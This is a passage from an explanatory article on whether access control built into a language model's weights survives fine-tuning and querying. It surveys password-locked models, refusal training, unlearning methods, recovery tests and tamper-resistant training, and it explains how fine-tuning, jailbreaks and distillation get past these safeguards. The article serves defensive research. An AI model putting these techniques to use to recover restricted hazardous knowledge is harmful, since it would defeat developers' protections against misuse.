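# Whether access control built into a model's weights can withstand fine-tuning and extensive querying

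## What weight-level access control is and who tries to get past it

Weight-level access control limits who can use certain knowledge in a language model through the model's own parameters, rather than through filters around it. It is a response to the dual-use problem, which arises when the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. For example, vaccine laboratories and weapon makers need much of the same virology, and a description of how intruders break into networks is useful to both defenders and attackers. If a developer trains a model on such material and releases it, everyone gets access, but leaving the material out also denies it to legitimate users. Computer security has long handled similar cases with least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the permissions a task requires. Applied to a language model, this rule would make restricted knowledge, such as advanced virology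 or offensive cybersecurity, available only to authorised users and leave the model's other capabilities unchanged.

### How developers divide access today

Companies that sell access to models already restrict what different users can get from them, mostly without changing the models' parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) lists the usual methods: training a model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that detect and reject dangerous queries, vetting customers, and offering some models only to some customers. Refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, so a clever input can get around them, and developers must retune them for every release. Vetting applies to whole accounts and whole models, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker in every area.

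One current example is a pair of products from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes them as having "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards against high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. According to the release announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable's users may look for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them, and when a safeguard is triggered, a model from Anthropic's Opus line handles the task instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept this arrangement for the next versions in November. Anthropic also continued to adjust the safeguards. Help Net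 Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1, by Anthropic's own count.

None of this is weight-level access control, because the vetted virologist and the general public use the same parameters. It can still be useful. Anthropic had its own staff and outside organisations attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. But those safeguards run on the provider's servers, so anyone who obtained the weights would not get the classifiers.

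At the other extreme, a developer could train a separate model for each kind of user and leave texts on subjects those users should not reach out of its training data, which is called data filtering. Roland and colleagues call separate models the gold standard but reject them as too expensive, since five combinations of permitted subjects take five full training runs. Most proposals for weight-level access control try to approximate these separate models with a single model.

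*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of weight-level access control. It factors a model's weight matrices so that the operator can use only part of each matrix for a given request. This limits the computations available to that request and can be reversed for the next. The scheme also shows that weights can't control access alone, because something outside them has to establish who is asking. One component reads signals about the request, a second decides how much of the model to grant, and only the last acts inside the network.

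### How knowledge gets into the parameters

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer sets these numbers in pretraining by running the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusting them slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

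Loss measures error in this process. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average it over many tokens. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one in ten. Training on virology papers encodes their regularities in the weights because those regularities help the model predict the text. They are not stored in a separate, labelled part of the model that someone could later erase, unless the developer has arranged for one.

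Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. An attacker can use the same procedure to make the model more likely to answer the questions it was trained to decline.

### Three states of restricted knowledge

Restricted knowledge can be suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but later training has stopped the model from showing it. Refusal training suppresses knowledge in this way. Unlearning is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge, but in many tests it only suppresses it.

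A model can lack knowledge of a subject either because the developer filtered out the texts about it before pretraining, or because the developer confined what those texts taught to a separable part of the network and then deleted that part. This is called removal when the resulting model is close to one that never learned the subject.

Alternatively, the ability to give restricted answers can be present in the weights but usable only with a key, such as a secret input or a secret set of numbers. This protection lasts as long as the key stays secret.

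A restricted capability can be missing from one copy of a model and present in another. Roland and colleagues built GRAM, a method that directs what a model learns about each restricted subject into its own module, a set of parameters that the operator can switch off or delete. A copy without the virology module lacks most of the knowledge stored in that module. The provider's own copy still has it, and when the researchers turned the module's contribution up from zero to full strength, performance on virology rose to almost that of a model trained on everything. A person who downloads the trimmed copy therefore faces quite different controls from a thief who takes the complete one, although both copies came from the same training.

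Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, do something similar for companies and public bodies whose staff have different clearances. They train an adapter (a small set of parameters added to a frozen model) on the records of each department or clearance level, and the surrounding system activates only the adapters that match a user's credentials. They prove that no answer draws on an adapter the user isn't cleared for. The proof assumes that users cannot tamper with their credentials, and it covers only what the adapters learned, so anything the shared base model learned in pretraining remains open to every user.

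### Four attackers

Attackers are in the strongest position when they have the weights, either because they stole them or because the developer published them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change. They can then work on a private machine with no classifier, no account to lose and no limit on attempts. They can fine-tune the model, edit any parameter, and switch on any module in the weights file.

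A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has less access. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy without seeing its parameters. The attacker's data changes the weights, but the provider can inspect the data, limit the training, test the result, and choose which modules the copy includes.

Most people can only send a model questions and read its answers. They cannot change its parameters, but they can rephrase a question, repeat it thousands of times, paste in material from elsewhere, or try a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to give an answer it was trained to withhold. They can also save the answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. One person can appear to the provider as many users. Anthropic, for example, describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands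 of fake accounts.

The last kind of attacker is an authorised user who misuses their account, or someone who has stolen it. Weight-level access control cannot stop this attacker, because it is designed to give authorised accounts the restricted answers. The remaining defences are vetting users and monitoring their activity. Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its current restricted model.

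### Recovery and relearning

If an attacker fine-tunes a controlled model on virology texts and it then does well on virology, the training may have restored knowledge that was still in the weights (recovery) or taught the model knowledge that the weights did not hold (relearning). The difference matters because recovery can return more than the texts contained, including facts the attacker did not have. Relearning requires the attacker to have the material already, and how well it works depends on the quality of that material.

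The attacked model's answers look alike whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge left in the weights or taught it again. To tell the difference, researchers give the same fine-tuning on the same texts to a second model of the same size that never trained on the restricted subject. The second model has nothing to recover, so all of its improvement comes from learning the texts. If the controlled model improves no faster and scores no higher at the end, then the control removed the knowledge, as far as that amount of training can show. If it scores clearly higher at the end, some of the knowledge was still in its weights.

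The second model also shows the best result a control can achieve. Anyone with the data and the means to train can take a comparable model that lacks the restricted knowledge and train it on the subject. A control on one particular model cannot make that harder, even if it makes that model's own parameters impossible to train. It can only avoid giving attackers an easier way to get the knowledge. The comparison becomes less informative as the attacker's budget grows, because with enough data the filtered model learns the subject too. It is also expensive, since it takes another pretraining run. Roland and colleagues compared their method with filtering at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and have not verified that their trends continue in the far larger models that companies sell.

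### How researchers measure what is left

The most direct measure of how much restricted knowledge a model can use is its loss on held-out texts about the subject. Higher loss means less usable knowledge. Another measure is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A model that scores near 25% may lack the knowledge or may be suppressing it, and researchers have to attack the model and test it again to find out which. Neither measure shows whether a person could use the model to do harm.

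Raw loss is awkward to compare across subjects and model sizes, because each further reduction takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training time. They train a reference model $R$ on all the data, restricted subjects included, and record its loss on each subject $D$ as training proceeds. To these points they fit a curve $L_D(s) = A(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$, which gives the loss after $s$ training steps. Read backwards, the curve gives the number of steps at which the reference model reached any given loss. If $\ell(M,D)$ is the loss of the tested model $M$ on subject $D$, the compute ratio is

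$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(R,D)\big)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts texts on the subject as well as the fully trained reference does, and a better model can score above 1. The developer wants a ratio near 1 on permitted subjects and a low ratio on restricted ones.

The researchers' first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics. With the module for stories about a deadline or time limit switched off, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the reference model had after 61% of its training. A model that had never trained on a deadline story scored 0.65. "Removed" therefore means that the model is about as good at a subject as one that never learned it. Such a model can still be fairly good, because it learns grammar, plot and most of the vocabulary from stories on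 other topics.

The ratio also exaggerates differences in loss. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, a ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a loss only about 5% above the reference model's. A small average gap may still matter, because Roland and colleagues found that the extra loss was concentrated on specialist terms in sample sentences on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They also note that their bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio can fall even as ability improves because the reference model grows along with the tested one.

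A low ratio on the restricted subject is weak evidence of access control unless the model does well on other subjects. DEMix, an older modular design in the same experiment, scored 0.26 on the removed topics, far below filtering, but it had learned little about anything and scored only 0.25 on the ordinary stories.

The experiment also illustrates the test for recovery. Averaged over the removed topics, the filtered models' scores rose from 0.78 to 0.87 after a small amount of fine-tuning on the missing stories, and all of that gain was relearning. GRAM rose from 0.77 to 0.86, a result within the margins of error of filtering. A model that had trained on every topic and then gone through an unlearning method called MaxEnt rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost level with the reference. It finished 0.11 above the filtered models after fine-tuning on the same stories, probably because unlearning had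 left knowledge in the weights.

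## Controls that leave the knowledge in the weights

A little fine-tuning undoes passwords in the prompt, refusal training and most unlearning methods, as it did with the MaxEnt model in the children's-story experiment. These methods train a finished model to act as if it lacked some knowledge, and the training counts as a success once the model acts that way, even if its weights still hold the knowledge.

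### Passwords in the prompt

A developer can make one model serve two kinds of user by training it to answer well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for another purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know whether an auditor could uncover a model's hidden abilities, so they needed models whose hidden abilities they could measure.

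They locked a model of about 7 billion parameters by training it on two sets of examples. When the prompt contained the password, the target was a good answer, usually from a copy of the same model that they had tuned for the task. When it didn't, the target was an answer from a much weaker model, typically one with a billion parameters. Most of the examples without the password had some other phrase in its place, which taught the model to respond only to the correct password. A locked model therefore writes code like the strong model when given the password and like the weak one otherwise. The strong model's skill has to stay in the weights so that the password can unlock it.

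The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a competition mathematics problem, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it needed more because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a worked solution. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers outperformed that model but often remained far below their own level with the password.

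Unlocking also spread between subjects. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics were as effective at unlocking the other branches as a sample from all of them. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on examples of one improved performance on the other. Results varied more across MMLU subjects, but training on one usually recovered the rest. Giving each subject its own password did not prevent this, although those locks were weaker from the start. This is a serious problem for access control, because if a virologist and a security researcher hold different passwords to the same model, an attacker with a few good examples from one field may be able to unlock both.

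An attacker who has no good answers to train on but can tell right answers from wrong ones can use reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely solved a problem, leaving few successes to reinforce. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often made reinforcement learning work faster. Locking a model so that it gives useless answers therefore makes the hidden ability harder to recover, but mainly for an attacker who has no examples.

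A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task that applies simple functions to digits. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still a small number. Another limit is that the strong behaviour was rehearsed during locking, so it may have been easier to bring back than an ability that a model hides for other reasons. The researchers also did not try to protect the models against jailbreaks, so the experiment does not show how well a password would hold up against someone who can only send prompts.

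Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, proposed a similar mechanism as an actual form of access control. Their key is a string of ten random tokens placed in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message. They train the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with this loss for questions about restricted knowledge:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a)-r(b)\,]\big),\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid k,x)}{p_0(y\mid k,x)}.$$

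Here $k$ is the key, $x$ the question, $a$ the preferred response and $b$ the rejected one. The probabilities $p$ come from the model in training and $p_0$ from a frozen copy of it, so $r(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made a response $y$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The detailed answer is preferred and the refusal rejected when the key is present, and the reverse holds when it is absent. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other, and it contains no term for the knowledge stored in the weights.

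In a test on medical questions, the version built on Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.8% of the time. Its MMLU score fell only from 65.2 to 63.9. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented biographies of 200 authors, then restricted access to a tenth of them. Accuracy was 94.75%, but a model that never refused would have scored 90.91%, because most of the questions were public. The published precision and recall imply that, without a key, the Llama 3 version answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions, and the two versions built on Llama 2 answered about 69 and 5.

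Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM only against guessing the key, and report no fine-tuning attack or jailbreak. They tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. This suggests that a partly correct key does not work, but blind guessing was never a realistic threat, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token keys. SudoLM keeps the restricted knowledge in the weights and ties it to a phrase, much as a password-locked model does, so anyone who can train the model could probably unlock that knowledge with a few good demonstrations. This is an inference from the results of Greenblatt and colleagues, who did not test SudoLM. All authorised users also share one key, which is fixed during training, so a single leak exposes the restricted knowledge until the developer retrains the model. Other methods use a key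 to rearrange the weights themselves, and the model does not run properly without it.

### Refusal training

Refusal training resembles SudoLM without a key. The developer shows the model harmful requests and trains it to prefer declining, whoever is asking. The model must still recognise a question about virology in order to decline it, and the training does not penalise it for being able to answer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes such training as discouraging the use of a capability on common inputs while leaving the capability intact. By 2023, several research groups had undone refusal training with very little fine-tuning.

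A learned refusal can still stop casual misuse of a hosted model. No one can try every possible jailbreak, so it is hard to establish whether the refusal would also stop a determined user. This difficulty was one of the motives for unlearning, which was meant to erase the knowledge so that a jailbreak could not retrieve it.

### How RMU and MaxEnt work

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge the developer wants to erase, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains the model normally on the retain set and reverses the training on the forget set, so that the correct next token becomes less probable. RMU and MaxEnt replace the reversed training with training toward a more specific target.

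RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on the model's internal state. As a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model so that forbidden text produces meaningless activations at a chosen layer, while other text produces the same activations as before. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations of the model in training, $h_0(x)$ for those of the original, and $u$ for a fixed random direction, the loss is

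$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{forget}}\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{retain}}\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets the size of the random target and $\alpha$ the weight given to preserving everything else. The later layers then receive a signal they cannot use, and the model's answers on the subject become useless.

The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the test of hazardous knowledge. An early version, CUT, pushed activations away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. The random direction replaced this target later. CUT changed the parameters of only three neighbouring layers and left the others untouched. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge.

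MaxEnt acts on the predictions instead. For every token of the forget set, it trains the model to give all $K$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the prediction $P_t$ and the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the short derivation showing that this is

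$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U})=\log K-H(P_t),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Since $\log K$ is constant, reducing the loss means making the model as uncertain as possible. A second term preserves ordinary performance on the retain set.

A model that was never trained on virology papers can still predict most of the ordinary words in one, so its loss is far lower than that of a uniform prediction, which is $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4, for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A model that predicts uniformly on one subject and fluently on all others must therefore still detect that subject.

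### Testing whether the facts are gone

Comparing an unlearned model with one that never trained on the subject can distinguish recovery from relearning, but it requires another pretraining run. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a method that needs less compute.

They start with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model is to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from random variation, as they would have if the true year had been the other one. Formally, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal means

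$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

To test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, researchers choose facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the exact years of unrelated events. They divide the facts at random into a set $T$ and a smaller set $V$ and apply unlearning to all of them. An attacker receives the unlearned model and the facts in $T$, fine-tunes the model on $T$, and is then scored on $V$. Neither the attacker nor the fine-tuning data supplies the answers in $V$, so if the model now gives them, they must have come from its weights.

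The design measures recovery and excludes relearning. Training on $T$ can teach the model the facts in $T$, the format of the questions, and that it should try to answer, but not the year of an event that appears only in $V$. If unlearning worked by hiding the whole collection, however, undoing the effect for $T$ should also undo much of it for $V$.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. Deeb and Roger filtered the WMDP questions to remove those that relied on the same information as others, which left 785 out of more than 3,000. Each test used 628 facts for $T$ and 157 for $V$. The unlearning step used plain prose, while the attack and the scoring used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one format.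 Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers, each tuned so that performance on other material fell by no more than 5%.

Their measure of success for the attack is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}.$$

Because the original model goes through the same fine-tuning, the ratio excludes any general benefit of practising the format. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, since guessing among four options already yields 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still roughly 83% of the original's margin over guessing. The attack also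 recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model released by the method's developers, so a poor reimplementation of RMU does not explain the result.

Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and the attack still recovered much of the unlearned material. To check whether their test could detect more selective hiding, they also taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. The suppressed birthdays had to still be in the weights, because the layers that had learned them did not change. Accuracy on these birthdays was 35% after suppression, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

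In a fourth set of facts, however, unlearning appeared to work. These were also random birthdays of invented people, taught by ordinary fine-tuning before unlearning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so these models scored at most 35% after the attack, not far above guessing. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same training. An earlier version of the paper reported successful recovery here too, but some names in that data appeared twice with different birthdays, and correcting the error changed the result.

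Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run are less deeply embedded in the model, and easier to erase, than facts learned in pretraining. In the online discussion of Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a reader proposed instead that random facts are easier to erase because the model memorises each one in isolation. Roger replied that the exact years of events are nearly as isolated, yet they were recovered as readily as the WMDP and MMLU facts. Whichever explanation is right, testing a method on recently taught facts, such as those about invented authors in the SudoLM experiment, can make it look more effective than it is.

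The same discussion included an objection to the test itself. Perfect removal might leave a gap in the model's knowledge so clearly defined that a little training on the subject would fill it in. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can recover the facts from the gap, an attacker can recover them too, so calling it a gap should not reassure a developer.

The test is more likely to make the opposite error and pass a model that still contains all the facts. This might happen if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. It might also happen if a model combined a password with real resistance to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning would not recover the facts but the password still would. The test also requires independent facts, so it cannot measure a skill such as programming, where each example helps with the next.

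### Why suppression comes undone quickly

Fine-tuning on a single worked solution cannot teach a model to program, and fine-tuning on a list of historical dates cannot teach it other dates. One of Deeb and Roger's held-out sets has 157 four-option questions. At two bits each, the answers amount to as much as 314 bits of information, and the fine-tuning data contains none of them. The data can still train the model to answer questions of this sort, which takes much less information, and the attacker needs no other change if the knowledge is intact.

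Suppression training usually makes one change that spoils every answer on a subject, because this is much easier than locating and altering the parameters behind each fact. Reversing the change on a few examples then reverses it for the others. This would explain why training on $T$ restores $V$, and why demonstrations in one subject also unlocked another in password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised its accuracy on two of four tasks, which may mean that almost any further training disturbs the lock.

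The loss functions used in unlearning also stop changing the model too early. Once the model's predictions on the forget set are nearly uniform, MaxEnt's loss is close to its minimum and its gradients are too small to change the weights much, even if the knowledge is still there. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) identifies these vanishing gradients as a weakness of entropy-based losses, though mainly because they make training slow and unstable. The need to protect other abilities may also help keep the knowledge in the weights, but it is not the main cause, since Deeb and Roger could often recover the facts even when unlearning did not try to protect those abilities.

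Training a model towards better target outputs does not solve this. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had almost perfectly unlearned Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle in the same way, was about as slow as the oracle. The two copies behaved alike and had been trained to copy the same oracle, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights already contained. The researchers got the same result with multiplication and division in a model that was supposed to know only addition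 and subtraction.

Researchers can't yet confirm this by reading the weights of a large model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore studies the question in a two-layer network whose stored knowledge researchers can inspect directly.

### What newer unlearning work claims

The most substantial reply comes from Lee and colleagues themselves. Since the copy that began with random weights was hard to retrain, they first apply an ordinary method such as MaxEnt and then train a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs. The suppressed knowledge hardly appears in those outputs, so little of it passes to the new network. To save computation, a variant called UNDO damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

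$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). Training on the unlearned model's outputs then repairs the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted fine-tuning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation and with labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining text. That result comes from small models and the language and arithmetic tasks. Lee and colleagues also report an improvement on WMDP. UNDO is better described as an approach to removal than as suppression, and its cost is correspondingly close to that of training the model again.

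Other researchers try to make unlearning last while still using little computation, by choosing more carefully what to change. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the distance a model's weights move is a poor guide to how well unlearning will last, because a large change may mostly affect weights that matter for other subjects, while a small one may affect exactly those that matter for the forbidden subject. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes part of the problem to minor components of the model's activations and adds a term, MCU, that targets them. Adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's set of historical years after a fine-tuning attack, with little effect on general ability. This is evidence that the model recovers the information more slowly or less fully, but not that the information is absent.

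Some recent work still defines success by the model's outputs. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) equates a uniform prediction with "thorough erasure". *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) flattens predictions only at the tokens that carry knowledge, which preserves the surrounding grammar, and claims to approximate a model that never acquired the knowledge. The resulting outputs are a more plausible imitation of ignorance than MaxEnt's, but the bilingual model's outputs were almost identical to those of a model that knew no Korean, and its weights still contained the language.

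The older findings come from 2023 and 2024 models, which are weak by current standards, but ordinary unlearning has not become noticeably harder to undo since then. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an unlearned model that regained its original accuracy on WMDP biology without any change to its weights. It also reports the conclusion that unlearning and safety fine-tuning both mainly obscure knowledge. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), the standard method NPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology to 26%, about the level of guessing. Three passes of fine-tuning on samples from the forget set raised it back to 51%, though some of that gain may be relearning, because the attack used the erased material itself. The paper claims that its own training hardens a model against fine-tuning enough to prevent this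 rebound. None of these newer papers shows a cheap method removing pretrained knowledge from a model as large as those companies now sell.

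## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

A little fine-tuning undoes refusal training and most unlearning, so some researchers add more training to protect them. Before release, the developer adjusts the weights so that an attacker's fine-tuning will fail, take much longer or ruin the model. Researchers call this tamper resistance. The restricted knowledge may still be in the weights, so the protection depends on how hard it is to train the model from those adjusted weights.

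### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known method, TAR (tampering attack resistance). Meta-learning usually searches for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR adapts it to search for weights from which the model learns the forbidden task badly.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. For restricted knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for forbidden text towards random vectors. They then repeated these steps 750 times:

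1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts forbidden text.
3. Estimate how to change the original weights so that the attack would have achieved less.
4. Measure how far the original model has drifted on ordinary text, combine the two corrections, and update the original weights. This is the outer loop.

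The objective has two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);D_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}),$$

$$a(\theta)=\varphi_K,\qquad \varphi_0=\theta,\qquad \varphi_{k+1}=\varphi_k-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_a(\varphi_k).$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will release, and $a$ is an attack drawn from a collection $\mathcal{A}$. The second line shows the simplest form of attack, which starts from $\theta$ and takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$ to reduce the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_a$, ending at the weights $a(\theta)$. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy does well on the forbidden texts $D_{\text{TR}}$. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, computed on the ordinary texts $D_{\text{retain}}$,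 is the usual prediction loss plus the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before this training began. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make it spike in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss soon fell again. They had more success applying MaxEnt's target, maximum uncertainty about the next token, to the attacked copy. This eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout the run.

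Step 3 needs an approximation. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))=J^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\varphi_K),\qquad J=(I-\eta H_{K-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_0),$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Working through this product is very costly for a model with billions of parameters, so TAR replaces $J$ with the identity matrix $I$. In other words, it computes the correction at the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original weights. This ignores the way a different starting point would change the path of the attack.

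### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Tamirisa and colleagues made a separate model for each restricted subject. The table gives each model's accuracy on WMDP in per cent, with the figures marked "after" averaged over the attacks. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects. Guessing gives 25%.

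| Restricted subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | Unrelated subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2, 64.9 | 28.1, 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5, 46.0 | 28.4, 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5, 42.2 | 23.6, 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

By these figures TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some attacks unlike the simulated ones worked better, including attacks that train an adapter. Their threat model excluded jailbreaks without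 fine-tuning, as well as attackers who can afford a large part of the cost of pretraining, since such attackers could train their own model.

Running a simulated attack at every update takes a lot of computation. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal instead train a second network to generate harmful adapters and train the defended model to withstand them. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier methods, with a loss of less than 0.5% on general benchmarks. The outside evaluations described below did not test AntiDote.

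### Making an attack backfire or training expensive

SEAM, from a 2026 paper called *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker's training go ahead but ties it to general damage. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its central loss as the cosine of the angle between two gradients, $g_h$ for harmful answers and $g_b$ for ordinary ones. Minimising it makes the gradients point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $-g_h$, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about

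$$-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_h=-\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_h\rVert\cos(g_b,g_h),$$

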